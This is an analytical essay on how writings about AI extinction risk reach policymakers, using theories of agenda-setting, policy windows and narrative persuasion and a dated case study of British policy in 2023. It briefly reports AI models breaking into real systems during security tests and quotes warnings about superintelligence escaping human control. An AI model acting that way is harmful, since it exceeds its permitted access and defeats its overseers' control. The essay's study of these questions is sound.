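# How essays and scenarios about AI risk reach policymakers and the public

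## What the writings are and what counts as influence

Writings about AI risk are books, essays, scenarios, open letters and social media posts on the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause very large harm, up to human extinction. Most warn of this harm, though some reject the warning. Since 2023, vice-presidents, ministers and legislators have read or cited a few of these texts, and journalists and campaigners often credit one of them with influencing a government. Such influence is hard to establish, because ChatGPT, a series of stronger models, heavy lobbying and the technological rivalry between the United States and China could each have influenced the same officials in the same years, even without these writings.

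### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, separates risks that already cause documented harm from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. Most of the writers discussed here use "AI risk" to mean the second kind. Bias, fraud and job losses are harms too, but a text about them makes a different claim. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. A confident account of the future appeals to officials in that position, whether or not it is right.

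Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many authors argue that an AGI could automate AI research, with each generation helping to build the next, so superintelligence might soon follow. Neither term has an agreed test, so two people who both predict AGI by 2030 may be predicting different things.

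p(doom) is shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such figures circulate easily and compare badly. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at its rival OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent. Both figures assume no stronger regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who gives 10 per cent on that assumption, 2 per cent if governments do step in, and even odds on their doing so has an overall p(doom) of 6 per cent (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2). A headline that drops the condition reports a belief the person may not hold.

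### The kinds of writing, 2014 to 2026

The modern literature starts with *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. It gave the subject much of its vocabulary. A book has room for objections and replies, but many people who can name Bostrom's thesis know it from reviews and interviews.

Open letters are short, make one demand or assertion, and get their influence from the people who sign them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that May.

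In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released *Situational Awareness*, the best-known example of the long essay. Such essays are book-length or nearly so, free online, and released under one author's name without a publisher or peer review. The blogger davekasten, who co-wrote an 80-page essay on AI risk in the same year, traces the form back to Montaigne and describes an essay as a guess at what might be true. He compares the present to the early Cold War, when the diplomat George Kennan set out his view of the Soviet Union in the "X Article" in *Foreign Affairs*. He thinks long essays have returned because people distrust established experts and readers now pay writers directly. This is a persuasive account of why people write them, but Kennan is a doubtful precedent for their influence. His article expanded on a telegram he had already sent through official channels,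 so his ideas had reached the government before the public saw them.

An essay by a company leader reads much like other essays about AI, but its author runs a firm that stands to gain or lose from AI policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, mostly about the benefits of AI, in October 2024. Ministers would meet with him even if he had written nothing, so it is difficult to separate the essay's effect from the effect of his access.

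A scenario is a detailed, step-by-step story of one possible future. Herman Kahn developed the technique for the US military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell later used it for corporate planning. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a more hopeful successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Scenarios differ from forecasts, which attach a date or probability to a checkable claim, although authors often mix the two. Detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true as told. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35 per cent.

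The resignation post is the shortest and most personal form. An employee of an AI company announces on social media that they are leaving and explains why. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic this way on 9 February 2026. Jacob Coxon did the same on 8 September 2026, and his post probably reached far more people than any essay on the subject has.

People who reject these warnings use the same forms of writing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen answered the 2023 letters with a long essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) sorts the narratives into three camps: people who warn of catastrophe from AGI, accelerationists who treat regulation as a threat to innovation and national advantage, and critical scholars who reject both futures and point instead to present-day surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. All three camps want governments to listen to them,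 and a claim that any of them succeeded should meet the same standard of evidence.

### From exposure to decision

A text influences policy through several steps. An official comes across it (exposure), understands what it claims (attention), changes a view because of it (belief), argues for that view in public (public statement), and finally signs, votes or spends differently (decision). Scholars of how governments use research have described similar sequences. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, by Landry, Amara and Lamari, follows social science research from transmission through cognition, reference, effort and influence to application. It finds that the main barrier is the first step, getting research passed on to users at all. People who write essays about AI risk have mostly passed that step, since they write for outsiders and often seek officials out. When their work fails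 to influence policy, it usually fails at a later step.

If half the officials at each stage went on to the next, only one in sixteen of those exposed would get as far as a decision, and half is a generous assumption.

Exposure is the easiest stage to count, but view counts are a misleading measure of how many people read a post. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported over 115 million views of Coxon's post on 9 September, and Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million in *Fortune* a day later, so the figure depends on the day. According to X's help page *About view counts*, someone who sees a post on the web and again on a phone counts as two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. In its developer documentation, X defines the underlying measure as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, so scrolling past a post adds as much as reading it carefully. The count also leaves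 out people who see the post only in a news article that embeds it or in a television report.

Sharing is poor evidence of reading as well. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), a study led by S. Shyam Sundar, examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75 per cent of shares, the person had not clicked on the link first. Extreme political content, and content that matched the user's own politics, drew more of these shares. According to Penn State, the data cover only Facebook, and only links that users in the United States had shared more than 100 times. The figure might also include people who had read the article elsewhere before sharing it. Even if many had, a link to a 100-page essay in an adviser's feed is weak evidence that the adviser opened it. The problem is smaller for a resignation post, because its text is already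 on the screen.

Readers can pay attention to an essay without agreeing with it, or agree with only part of it. Davekasten accepts Aschenbrenner's description of the problem but rejects many of his solutions. Whether an official with the same reaction counts as persuaded depends on whether the tally measures agreement with the description or with the solutions.

A text can also change how much someone cares about an issue without changing what they believe about it. Salience is the importance of an issue to a person compared with other issues. Suppose a voter has thought for years that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, but has never mentioned it to a canvasser. After reading a viral post, she still says one in ten, but AI is now her second-biggest concern, after rent. Pollsters who asked her only about the danger would find no effect, though they would find a large one if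 they asked her to name the country's most important problems. A text can also change belief without changing salience, as when a reader accepts an argument but goes back to worrying about hospitals. Political scientists call influence over which issues people attend to agenda-setting.

Much of the evidence consists of public statements because they are easier to find than beliefs. A statement may honestly report a changed mind, or it may be what scholars of research use call symbolic, meaning that the speaker cites a text to lend authority to a decision already made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both *Situational Awareness* and the Center for AI Safety's statement, which shows that its authors knew the two texts but not that either one changed their minds. Even after a policymaker makes a public statement, budgets,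 coalition partners, courts and rival departments can affect the decision. Some decisions don't depend on the policymaker's own reading or beliefs at all, as when a minister who has read nothing and has no particular view acts because constituents keep writing in.

### Tracing a single case

Process tracing is the usual method for judging whether one event led to another within a single case. The investigator works out the implications of each step in a causal claim and checks them against dated documents and testimony. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) distinguishes four tests of the evidence, according to whether passing is necessary, sufficient, both or neither for accepting the claim.

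| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible |
| Hoop | Still in the running, unconfirmed | Eliminated |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat weaker, still possible |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals eliminated | Eliminated |

He illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its murdered trainer. The dog's silence in the night is a straw in the wind, since it hints that the intruder was someone the dog knew. The drugged mutton that a maid carried to the stable is a smoking gun for the narrower claim that the plot began in the trainer's household. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in politics.

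Four questions adapt the method to officials and texts:

- Did the official say they had read the text?
- Did their position change after it appeared?
- Had they, or their institution, held that position before?
- Did a decision follow that would otherwise be hard to explain?

James Mahoney, in an abstract that BetterEvaluation reproduces, writes that such tests can help establish that an initial event took place, that a later outcome occurred, and that the first caused the second. Showing that an official read a text and changed position establishes the event and the outcome. Establishing cause depends on the remaining two questions, which popular accounts of influential essays tend to leave out. If an official doesn't mention reading the text, that proves little, because an adviser's briefing may have conveyed its ideas. But if the official held the position before the text appeared, the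 text did not create it.

Suppose an essay called *The Last Rehearsal* appears online in March. In May a digital minister, who had told parliament in January that existing law was enough, tells an interviewer that she read the essay on a flight and could not sleep. In June she announces a plan to require licences for the largest AI training runs, and parliament passes it in November. Campaigners credit the essay. She did read it, and her position changed afterwards, but her own ministry had already proposed licences in a consultation paper the previous autumn, and a neighbouring country passed a similar law in April. The licensing scheme can therefore be explained without the essay. The stronger evidence of influence is a clause that requires companies to rehearse shutting down their models every ninety days, an idea that appears in the essay's fourth chapter but in neither the consultation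 paper nor the neighbour's law.

The essay probably shaped that clause and may have made the minister more willing to sign. There is almost no evidence that the country licenses AI because of the essay.

A 2019 addendum to Collier's article recommends two refinements, and both apply to the minister's case. First, rival explanations can both be true. The minister could have taken the policy from the consultation paper and the confidence to adopt it from the essay. Second, investigators can replace pass or fail with probabilities, using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds on a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the drafters drew on the essay, and judges the ninety-day clause ten times likelier if they did than if they did not. The odds become 10 to 4, or a probability of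 about 71 per cent. Most of the dispute will then be about the figure of ten, which is more useful to dispute than whether the essay was "influential".

### The texts nobody traces

Even careful tracing of famous texts can give a false picture of what such texts usually do. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed this problem with an example from economic development. Scholars who studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico saw that all of them repressed or co-opted organised labour, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among the East Asian cases, but only 7 per cent across the wider sample, where the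 slope was slightly negative. The earlier scholars had missed this because they had not studied slow-growing countries, which repressed labour just as often.

It is easy to make the same mistake with essays. In addition, a text often becomes famous because a powerful person mentioned it, so a sample of famous texts is partly a sample of texts already known to have reached powerful people. Suppose 300 substantial pieces on AI risk appeared over three years, ten became famous, and officials acted on three of those ten and none of the others. Anyone who studied only the famous ten would find a success rate of 30 per cent, when the true rate was 1 per cent.

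A single well-traced case can still establish whether one text influenced one minister, but not how often texts influence ministers. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that arguments over such bias often stall because people disagree about what outcome a study is explaining and what it should compare the cases with. For AI-risk writing, the natural comparison is with similar texts that had less influence.

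Sharma and Coxon both resigned from Anthropic, announced it on X and warned of danger, though NE Herald's *'World in peril'* quotes Sharma as worrying about a series of interconnected crises and not AI alone. His post spread widely enough for a television segment, Good Morning America's *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026). Seven months later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's warning had spread so widely when so many earlier ones had not. Inside knowledge and a public exit cannot be the whole answer, because Sharma had both. Timing might be part of it, since Coxon resigned in the week that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models breaking into real systems during security tests. Someone who had studied only Coxon's post would have had little reason to consider timing.

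## Theories of how a text can move policy

Timing is important in several of the theories political scientists and communication researchers have developed about how ideas reach governments. None of these theories was written with AI in mind. They differ on whether a text must reach the general public, a well-informed colleague, or a specialist on a legislator's staff before it can matter. Their predictions therefore differ too, and a researcher can check them against the record of a particular essay or post.

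### Setting the agenda

McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested the idea that news coverage influences which issues voters consider important, even if it rarely changes their opinions on those issues. During the 1968 presidential campaign they interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each one to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks they collected political coverage from the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied almost all of the town's campaign news. They sorted the answers and the stories into 15 categories, and separated prominent stories, such as a front-page lead or a television item of 45 seconds or more, from minor ones.

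The emphasis the media gave to the main issues matched the voters' emphasis almost perfectly. The correlation was +.967 for prominent stories and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that these figures do not prove that the media set the agenda. They had compared the voters as a group with the media as a group, and their tables list only five main issues, so a very high correlation is less surprising than it would be with fifty. Voters and editors might also have been reacting to the same events. McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely, since most voters see a presidential campaign only through the news. They had better evidence from the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate. If these voters mainly noticed news about their own side, their priorities should have followed the coverage of that side. But in 18 of 24 comparisons,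 their priorities were closer to the coverage as a whole.

Later studies have mostly found correlations of +.50 or better, which is still substantial. Experiments have also provided causal evidence, which the Chapel Hill study did not. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) edited television newscasts to add stories about a chosen problem, such as weaknesses in US defences. People who watched the altered newscasts for a week generally came to rate that problem as more important.

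If AI-risk writing works through agenda-setting, a widely covered essay should lead more people to name AI among the country's main problems but barely change how dangerous they think it is. The increase should come after the coverage and be largest among people who follow the news. A rebuttal should have much the same effect as a warning, even if the writer wants the public to worry about something else, because both put AI in the headlines.

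### Opinion leaders

Many people hear about an essay only from someone who has read it. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, recalls how researchers came to study this. In the 1940s, Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues published a study of a presidential election for which they had repeatedly interviewed the same sample of voters in an Ohio town. Few voters changed their minds, and those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. The researchers suspected that ideas spread in two steps, from the media to a few attentive "opinion leaders", and from them to everyone else.

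The Ohio study relied on people's own accounts of who had influenced whom. In *Personal Influence* (1955), Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to trace the conversations themselves. They asked women in Decatur, Illinois, about decisions on food, fashion, films and politics, then interviewed the people the women said they had talked to. Research of this kind showed that who influences whom depends on the subject. Husbands influenced wives on politics, and young women advised older women on fashion. Katz reviewed the evidence in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and concluded that the research largely supported the hypothesis but also refined it considerably.

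A later study of doctors in four Midwestern towns is a closer model for government, because doctors, like officials, make professional decisions under uncertainty. Katz reports that he and his colleagues used pharmacy records to date each doctor's first prescription of a new antibiotic, and asked the doctors to name their closest colleagues. The doctors named most often were the earliest to adopt the drug, and members of a clique tended to adopt it together. Drug company representatives brought the first news, colleagues then shared opinions, and a journal article served as confirmation.

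Katz came to think that influence probably passes through more than two steps, that it tends to come from equals rather than superiors, and that leaders and followers mostly exchange roles. He also noted that influential people can lead resistance to a new idea.

An AI-risk essay that worked through opinion leaders could change policy with very few readers, so readership figures would be almost useless as a measure of its influence. Officials would remember a conversation with a colleague better than the text and repeat the simplified version they had heard, including any mistakes in it. Offices whose staff know one another would take up the idea at about the same time. A minister would be more likely to act on a recommendation from another minister than on a direct appeal from a famous author.

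### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that public concern about most domestic "crises" follows a five-stage cycle of rising interest and then boredom, which does not reflect changes in the problem itself.

In the *pre-problem stage*, the problem already exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. A dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, then starts the stage of *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*. People become frightened, but they are confident that the problem can be solved quickly without changing society much. In the next stage, *realising the cost of significant progress*, the public learns that a solution would require money and sacrifice, and that the problem partly results from arrangements that benefit many people. Downs gives the example of cars, which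 cause smog and congestion but also give millions of Americans mobility.

A *gradual decline of intense public interest* follows. Some people get discouraged, some suppress the thought because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually entering its own stage of discovery. In the *post-problem stage*, the issue receives only occasional attention. Institutions founded at the height of concern almost always persist, so the issue does not return to its starting point. For example, the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for the War on Poverty, still existed after poverty had faded as a central public issue.

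Under this theory, a viral warning about AI would bring a sharp rise in concern and confident promises of legislation. Both should fade once voters and legislators consider how much growth or military advantage a slowdown would sacrifice, even if the danger is increasing. The warning's lasting effect would then depend on what officials set up before that happened. Two years later, an institute that still has a budget, or a reporting duty that companies still have to meet, would be better evidence of that effect than continued discussion of the warning.

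Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems generally make a minority suffer, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI risk clearly meets the second condition. It fits the others less well, since extinction would harm everyone, and new models and incidents keep making the subject exciting again. Attention might therefore last longer than the cycle suggests, and the months after September 2026 will be an early test.

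### Policy windows

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government who worked on health and transport. He wanted to know why officials suddenly take up some ideas after ignoring them for years. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his answer, which divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream the ideas and proposals that people inside and outside government have developed, and the politics stream conditions such as the national mood or a change of government.

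The streams develop largely independently, and an idea reaches the agenda when all three come together during a "policy window", which is often brief. Policy entrepreneurs, who spend time, energy and resources promoting a change, help join the streams by presenting their preferred proposal as the answer to a problem officials already care about.

Policy proposals often come before the problems they address. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces passages in which Kingdon writes that people develop solutions partly out of self-interest, such as keeping a job or expanding an office, and not necessarily in response to a problem. Researchers, congressional staff and interest groups try out ideas over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then revise them and try again. Kingdon calls this "softening up" and says it often takes years. The process produces some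 new ideas but more often recombines old ones.

If Kingdon is right, when an essay appears may have little to do with when it takes effect. Its proposals might circulate in draft bills and hearings for years and advance only after an accident, a scandal or an election. Authors with a workable proposal ready would have an advantage, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch. An essay that described a danger vividly but proposed nothing might help open a policy window, which officials might then use to pass somebody else's bill.

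The theory is easy to apply too generously, since a researcher can describe almost any success as an open window after the fact. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022, and report that critics have faulted applications for a lack of rigour and inconsistent definitions. To test the theory fairly on AI-risk writing, a researcher would need to define a window before looking at the outcome and include windows that closed without any new policy.

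### Epistemic communities

Peter Haas argued in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) that when officials face a technical problem they do not understand, they turn to experts, who can then influence how officials define the problem and which options they consider. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. For example, he argued that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials helped bring about international limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

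Haas distinguished such a community from an interest group by how its members respond to evidence that undermines their beliefs about causes. He expected them to withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would continue. He advised researchers to identify a community's members, establish what they believe, trace their contact with decision-makers, and look for other credible outcomes that their influence prevented.

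An AI-risk essay might mainly help members of an epistemic community agree on a vocabulary and a list of demands. If so, governments would adopt similar measures wherever members held advisory posts, even in countries where few people had read the essay. Whether the AI-safety network counts as an epistemic community is debatable, because its members agree more about goals than about standards of evidence.

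The order of events can help tell these explanations apart. In agenda-setting, news coverage raises public concern, which puts pressure on officials. An epistemic community can persuade a government to act before most voters have heard of the problem. If public concern rises only after the government has acted, that concern probably did not cause the decision, however much coverage the text received.

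### Stories and arguments

The theories so far explain how a text gets into government better than they explain why its readers believe it. Psychologists have studied how reading a story differs from reading an argument, which is especially relevant to scenarios.

Green and Brock, in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story, with the reader's attention, imagery and feelings all focused on it. In their experiments, people read a story, then reported how absorbed they had been and what they believed about related subjects. In one story a psychiatric patient kills a child in a shopping mall, and the questions covered how common such attacks are and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. More absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it.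 Instructions that reduced absorption also reduced the story's effect on beliefs.

Stories may persuade because absorbed readers are less inclined to argue back. A story also tends to leave its premises unstated, which gives a sceptical reader less to reject. Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to readers' absorption or beliefs. This suggests that a preface describing a scenario as only one possible future may do little to limit its effect on what readers believe.

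Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group tended to give better odds to the candidate they had imagined winning. Carroll found a similar effect in a second experiment, about a university football team's coming season. He attributed the results to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

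How easily readers can imagine a risk seems to matter. Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease, and those given vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than those given concrete ones. Superintelligence is hard to picture, so an abstract warning about it might have the same problem. A scenario with dates, invented companies and meetings in the White House gives readers something easier to imagine.

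If scenarios persuade in this way, people who read one should raise their estimate of how likely its ending is more than people who read an argument for the same conclusion, and the most absorbed readers should change their estimates most. An equally vivid story in which AI cures most diseases should be just as persuasive, so a scenario's persuasiveness is weak evidence of its accuracy.

### The conjunction argument

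However convincing it is, added detail cannot make a story more probable, because for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) named the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging A and B together more likely than A alone. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, a bright former philosophy student who cared about social justice. About 85 per cent judged her more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Critics reply that some participants may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer was reasonable.

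Another experiment in the same paper avoids this objection and is more relevant to AI. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The second group gave an average estimate of 0.47 per cent, against 0.14 per cent in the first, even though an invasion is only one of many possible reasons for a suspension. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could have misread it by contrasting it with the other. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe.

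A small change in the probability of each step can greatly change the probability of the whole scenario. If a scenario has ten independent steps, lowering the chance of each from 90 to 80 per cent lowers the chance of the whole scenario from about 35 per cent to about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). A reader who correctly thinks that every step is likely may wrongly conclude that the whole scenario is likely too.

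Scenario writers know that each added step makes the whole scenario less likely, but they have a reasonable case for including the detail. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that working out the whole picture in *AI 2027* made them notice questions and connections they had missed. An essay that predicts only that AI will be dangerous by 2030 may depend on the same steps without listing them, and leaving them out does not make them any more likely. A dated, step-by-step account exposes its assumptions, so critics can say which step is wrong and why.

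The steps in a good scenario also depend on one another. If the first has an 80 per cent chance, and each of the nine later steps has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 50 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.95⁹). And many paths may lead to the same outcome. If five mutually exclusive scenarios all end in catastrophe, and each has an 11 per cent chance, then each is probably false, but together they give a 55 per cent chance of catastrophe.

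The conjunction argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that events will unfold exactly as a scenario describes, but not to dismiss its ending. The reply that many paths could lead to the same ending only works, though, if someone identifies those paths and estimates how likely they are. Many other paths avoid disaster, and a reader who has spent two hours on one vivid path to disaster may find them hard to imagine.

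### Forecasts that change the future

A forecast about people can affect what they do. In 1948, the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Researchers in the sociology of expectations have found similar effects in technology. Harro van Lente described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Engineers announce what will soon be possible, funders and competitors plan on that basis, and their spending makes the promise more likely to come true. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, is a common example. Chip makers invested enough to keep up with it partly because they expected their competitors to do the same.

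Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) examines the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a case with unusually good data. The model gives a theoretical price for an option, the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, actual prices fitted the model poorly. Traders then began using sheets of prices calculated from the model, buying options that looked cheap by that standard and selling those that looked expensive. The fit improved greatly over the following years but worsened after the 1987 stock market crash. MacKenzie calls a model "performative" when its use affects the market it describes, and "counterperformative" when its use makes the market less like the model.

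Most AI-risk writers hope that their forecasts will be counterperformative, meaning that publishing them makes the predicted outcome less likely. If a government reads that AI will escape human control in 2030, imposes strict rules, and nothing goes wrong, the forecast may look foolish even though it was useful. A forecast that China is about to win a race to superintelligence could have the opposite effect. If the American government believes the forecast, it will spend more and share less, and the Chinese government may respond in the same way.

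*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies securitisation theory to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The theory holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the audience agrees, which legitimises measures that would normally be unacceptable. The critique points out that Aschenbrenner uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three concern a race with China, and only one unambiguously concerns the danger AI poses to humanity.

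The critique cites a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on how great powers have responded to threats such as nuclear weapons, ozone depletion and climate change. Sears found that efforts to protect humanity as a whole tended to fail when governments prioritized national security. The critique adds that a government can race without a real competitor. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb project failed, and later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

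One commenter on the critique answered similar complaints by saying that Aschenbrenner was making empirical claims, and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true. If China is in fact racing, a writer who says so has not necessarily made the race worse. The critique also has weaker evidence than MacKenzie, who could show that traders used the model and that prices then moved towards it. Word counts show how Aschenbrenner framed the issue, but not whether any official adopted his framing. The US government had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, twenty months before *Situational Awareness* appeared, so the essay may have intensified the race but cannot have started it.

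## 2023: open letters, a newspaper essay and the British AI Safety Summit

The order of events is easier to establish for Britain in 2023, because almost every step is recorded in a dated document. In March the government proposed to regulate AI lightly. By November it had hosted the first global summit on AI safety and announced an institute to test advanced models. Four famous warnings about AI appeared in the same months, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the change.

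At the outset, the government's policy was set out in a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the law firm Ropes & Gray's briefing *Is the UK's approach to AI regulation evolving* dates to 29 March. The government planned to rely on existing regulators in each sector instead of creating a new one, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. When the White Paper came out, newspapers were only beginning to report the first of the four warnings, so it shows what ministers thought before any of the warnings could have had much effect.

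### Two appeals in March

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. According to Fortune (2023), the letter also asked governments for longer-lasting measures, including liability rules for harm caused by AI, more public money for safety research, and new regulators dedicated to AI.

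The institute's web page gives the letter's date as 22 March, but Fortune reported it as news on 29 March, when it had just over 1,100 signatories. The later date is the right starting point for tracing what the letter could have influenced. The page now lists 31,810 signatures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. In an article for TIME that week, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes his reason, which was that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

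A reporter read that line to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, on 30 March. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter. The reporter said the claim sounded crazy, then asked whether it was. Jean-Pierre said the administration had seen the pause letter and understood its concerns. But she gave the same answer to both texts, saying that the White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the previous October and that a "comprehensive process", a phrase she used five times, was under way.

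Both texts came up at White House press briefings within days, which very little writing ever does. Applying the four questions, however, reveals almost no sign that they influenced the administration. Officials knew of the letter, but their spokeswoman announced nothing new and pointed to a five-month-old policy. President Biden did sign an executive order on AI that October. The process Jean-Pierre described is enough to explain why there was an order, though not everything in it. No government imposed the pause, and the leading companies went on training larger models.

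### An investor's essay

Two weeks after the letter, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth made a similar case in a *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and owned a small share of Anthropic. He had also signed the pause letter, though he acknowledged that some of its signatures were fake and that some researchers it cited disagreed with it.

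He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that develops without supervision and can transform the world around it. He argued that a few companies were racing to build one with no public oversight and no plan for controlling it. The computing power used to train AI models had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, while by his 2021 count the main laboratories together employed fewer than 100 people to work on alignment.

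Hogarth proposed that regulators treat narrowly useful AI like a new drug, which has to pass trials. They would treat God-like AI like gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Under a scheme he called "the Island", only researchers inside a single secure facility could legally work on such systems. His precedent was CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. He also urged officials to question AI leaders under oath, and to regulate access to the most advanced hardware before the end of 2023.

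On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers had announced the taskforce in March, before his essay appeared, in a review of foreign and security policy, and added the money in April. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, cites his career, his venture fund and the annual *State of AI* report he had co-written since 2018 as reasons for the choice. It does not mention the essay, but that is weak evidence that the essay played no part. A press release would be unlikely to include the fact that the new chair had just accused the companies he was about to work with of running a dangerous race.

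Distinctive ideas are a better guide, like the ninety-day clause in the invented case of the digital minister. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported in June that the prime minister hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a "CERN style research centre". The link to Hogarth is weaker than it seems, because the American scientist Gary Marcus had already proposed a CERN for AI in 2017. Hogarth also wanted the companies to become such a body, which is far more radical than opening a research centre next to them. The summit produced neither the centre nor the regulator.

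The match with Hogarth's argument is closer on access to models. He had complained that only private companies could examine the most powerful models in their raw state, and by the time of his appointment the companies had promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to models for safety research. The government also changed its description of the taskforce in June. On 7 June it said the taskforce would help "build and adopt" safe AI, and eleven days later, with Hogarth in charge, it said the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". Downing Street had already given the taskforce a safety role in May, so the new emphasis did not start with Hogarth, but he was very well placed to strengthen it.

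Hogarth argued for government action from outside government for two months, then became the official in charge of some of it. If his essay had any effect, the largest was probably to make him a more visible candidate for that job. Most theories of influence are instead about a text's effect on its readers.

### What came first in May

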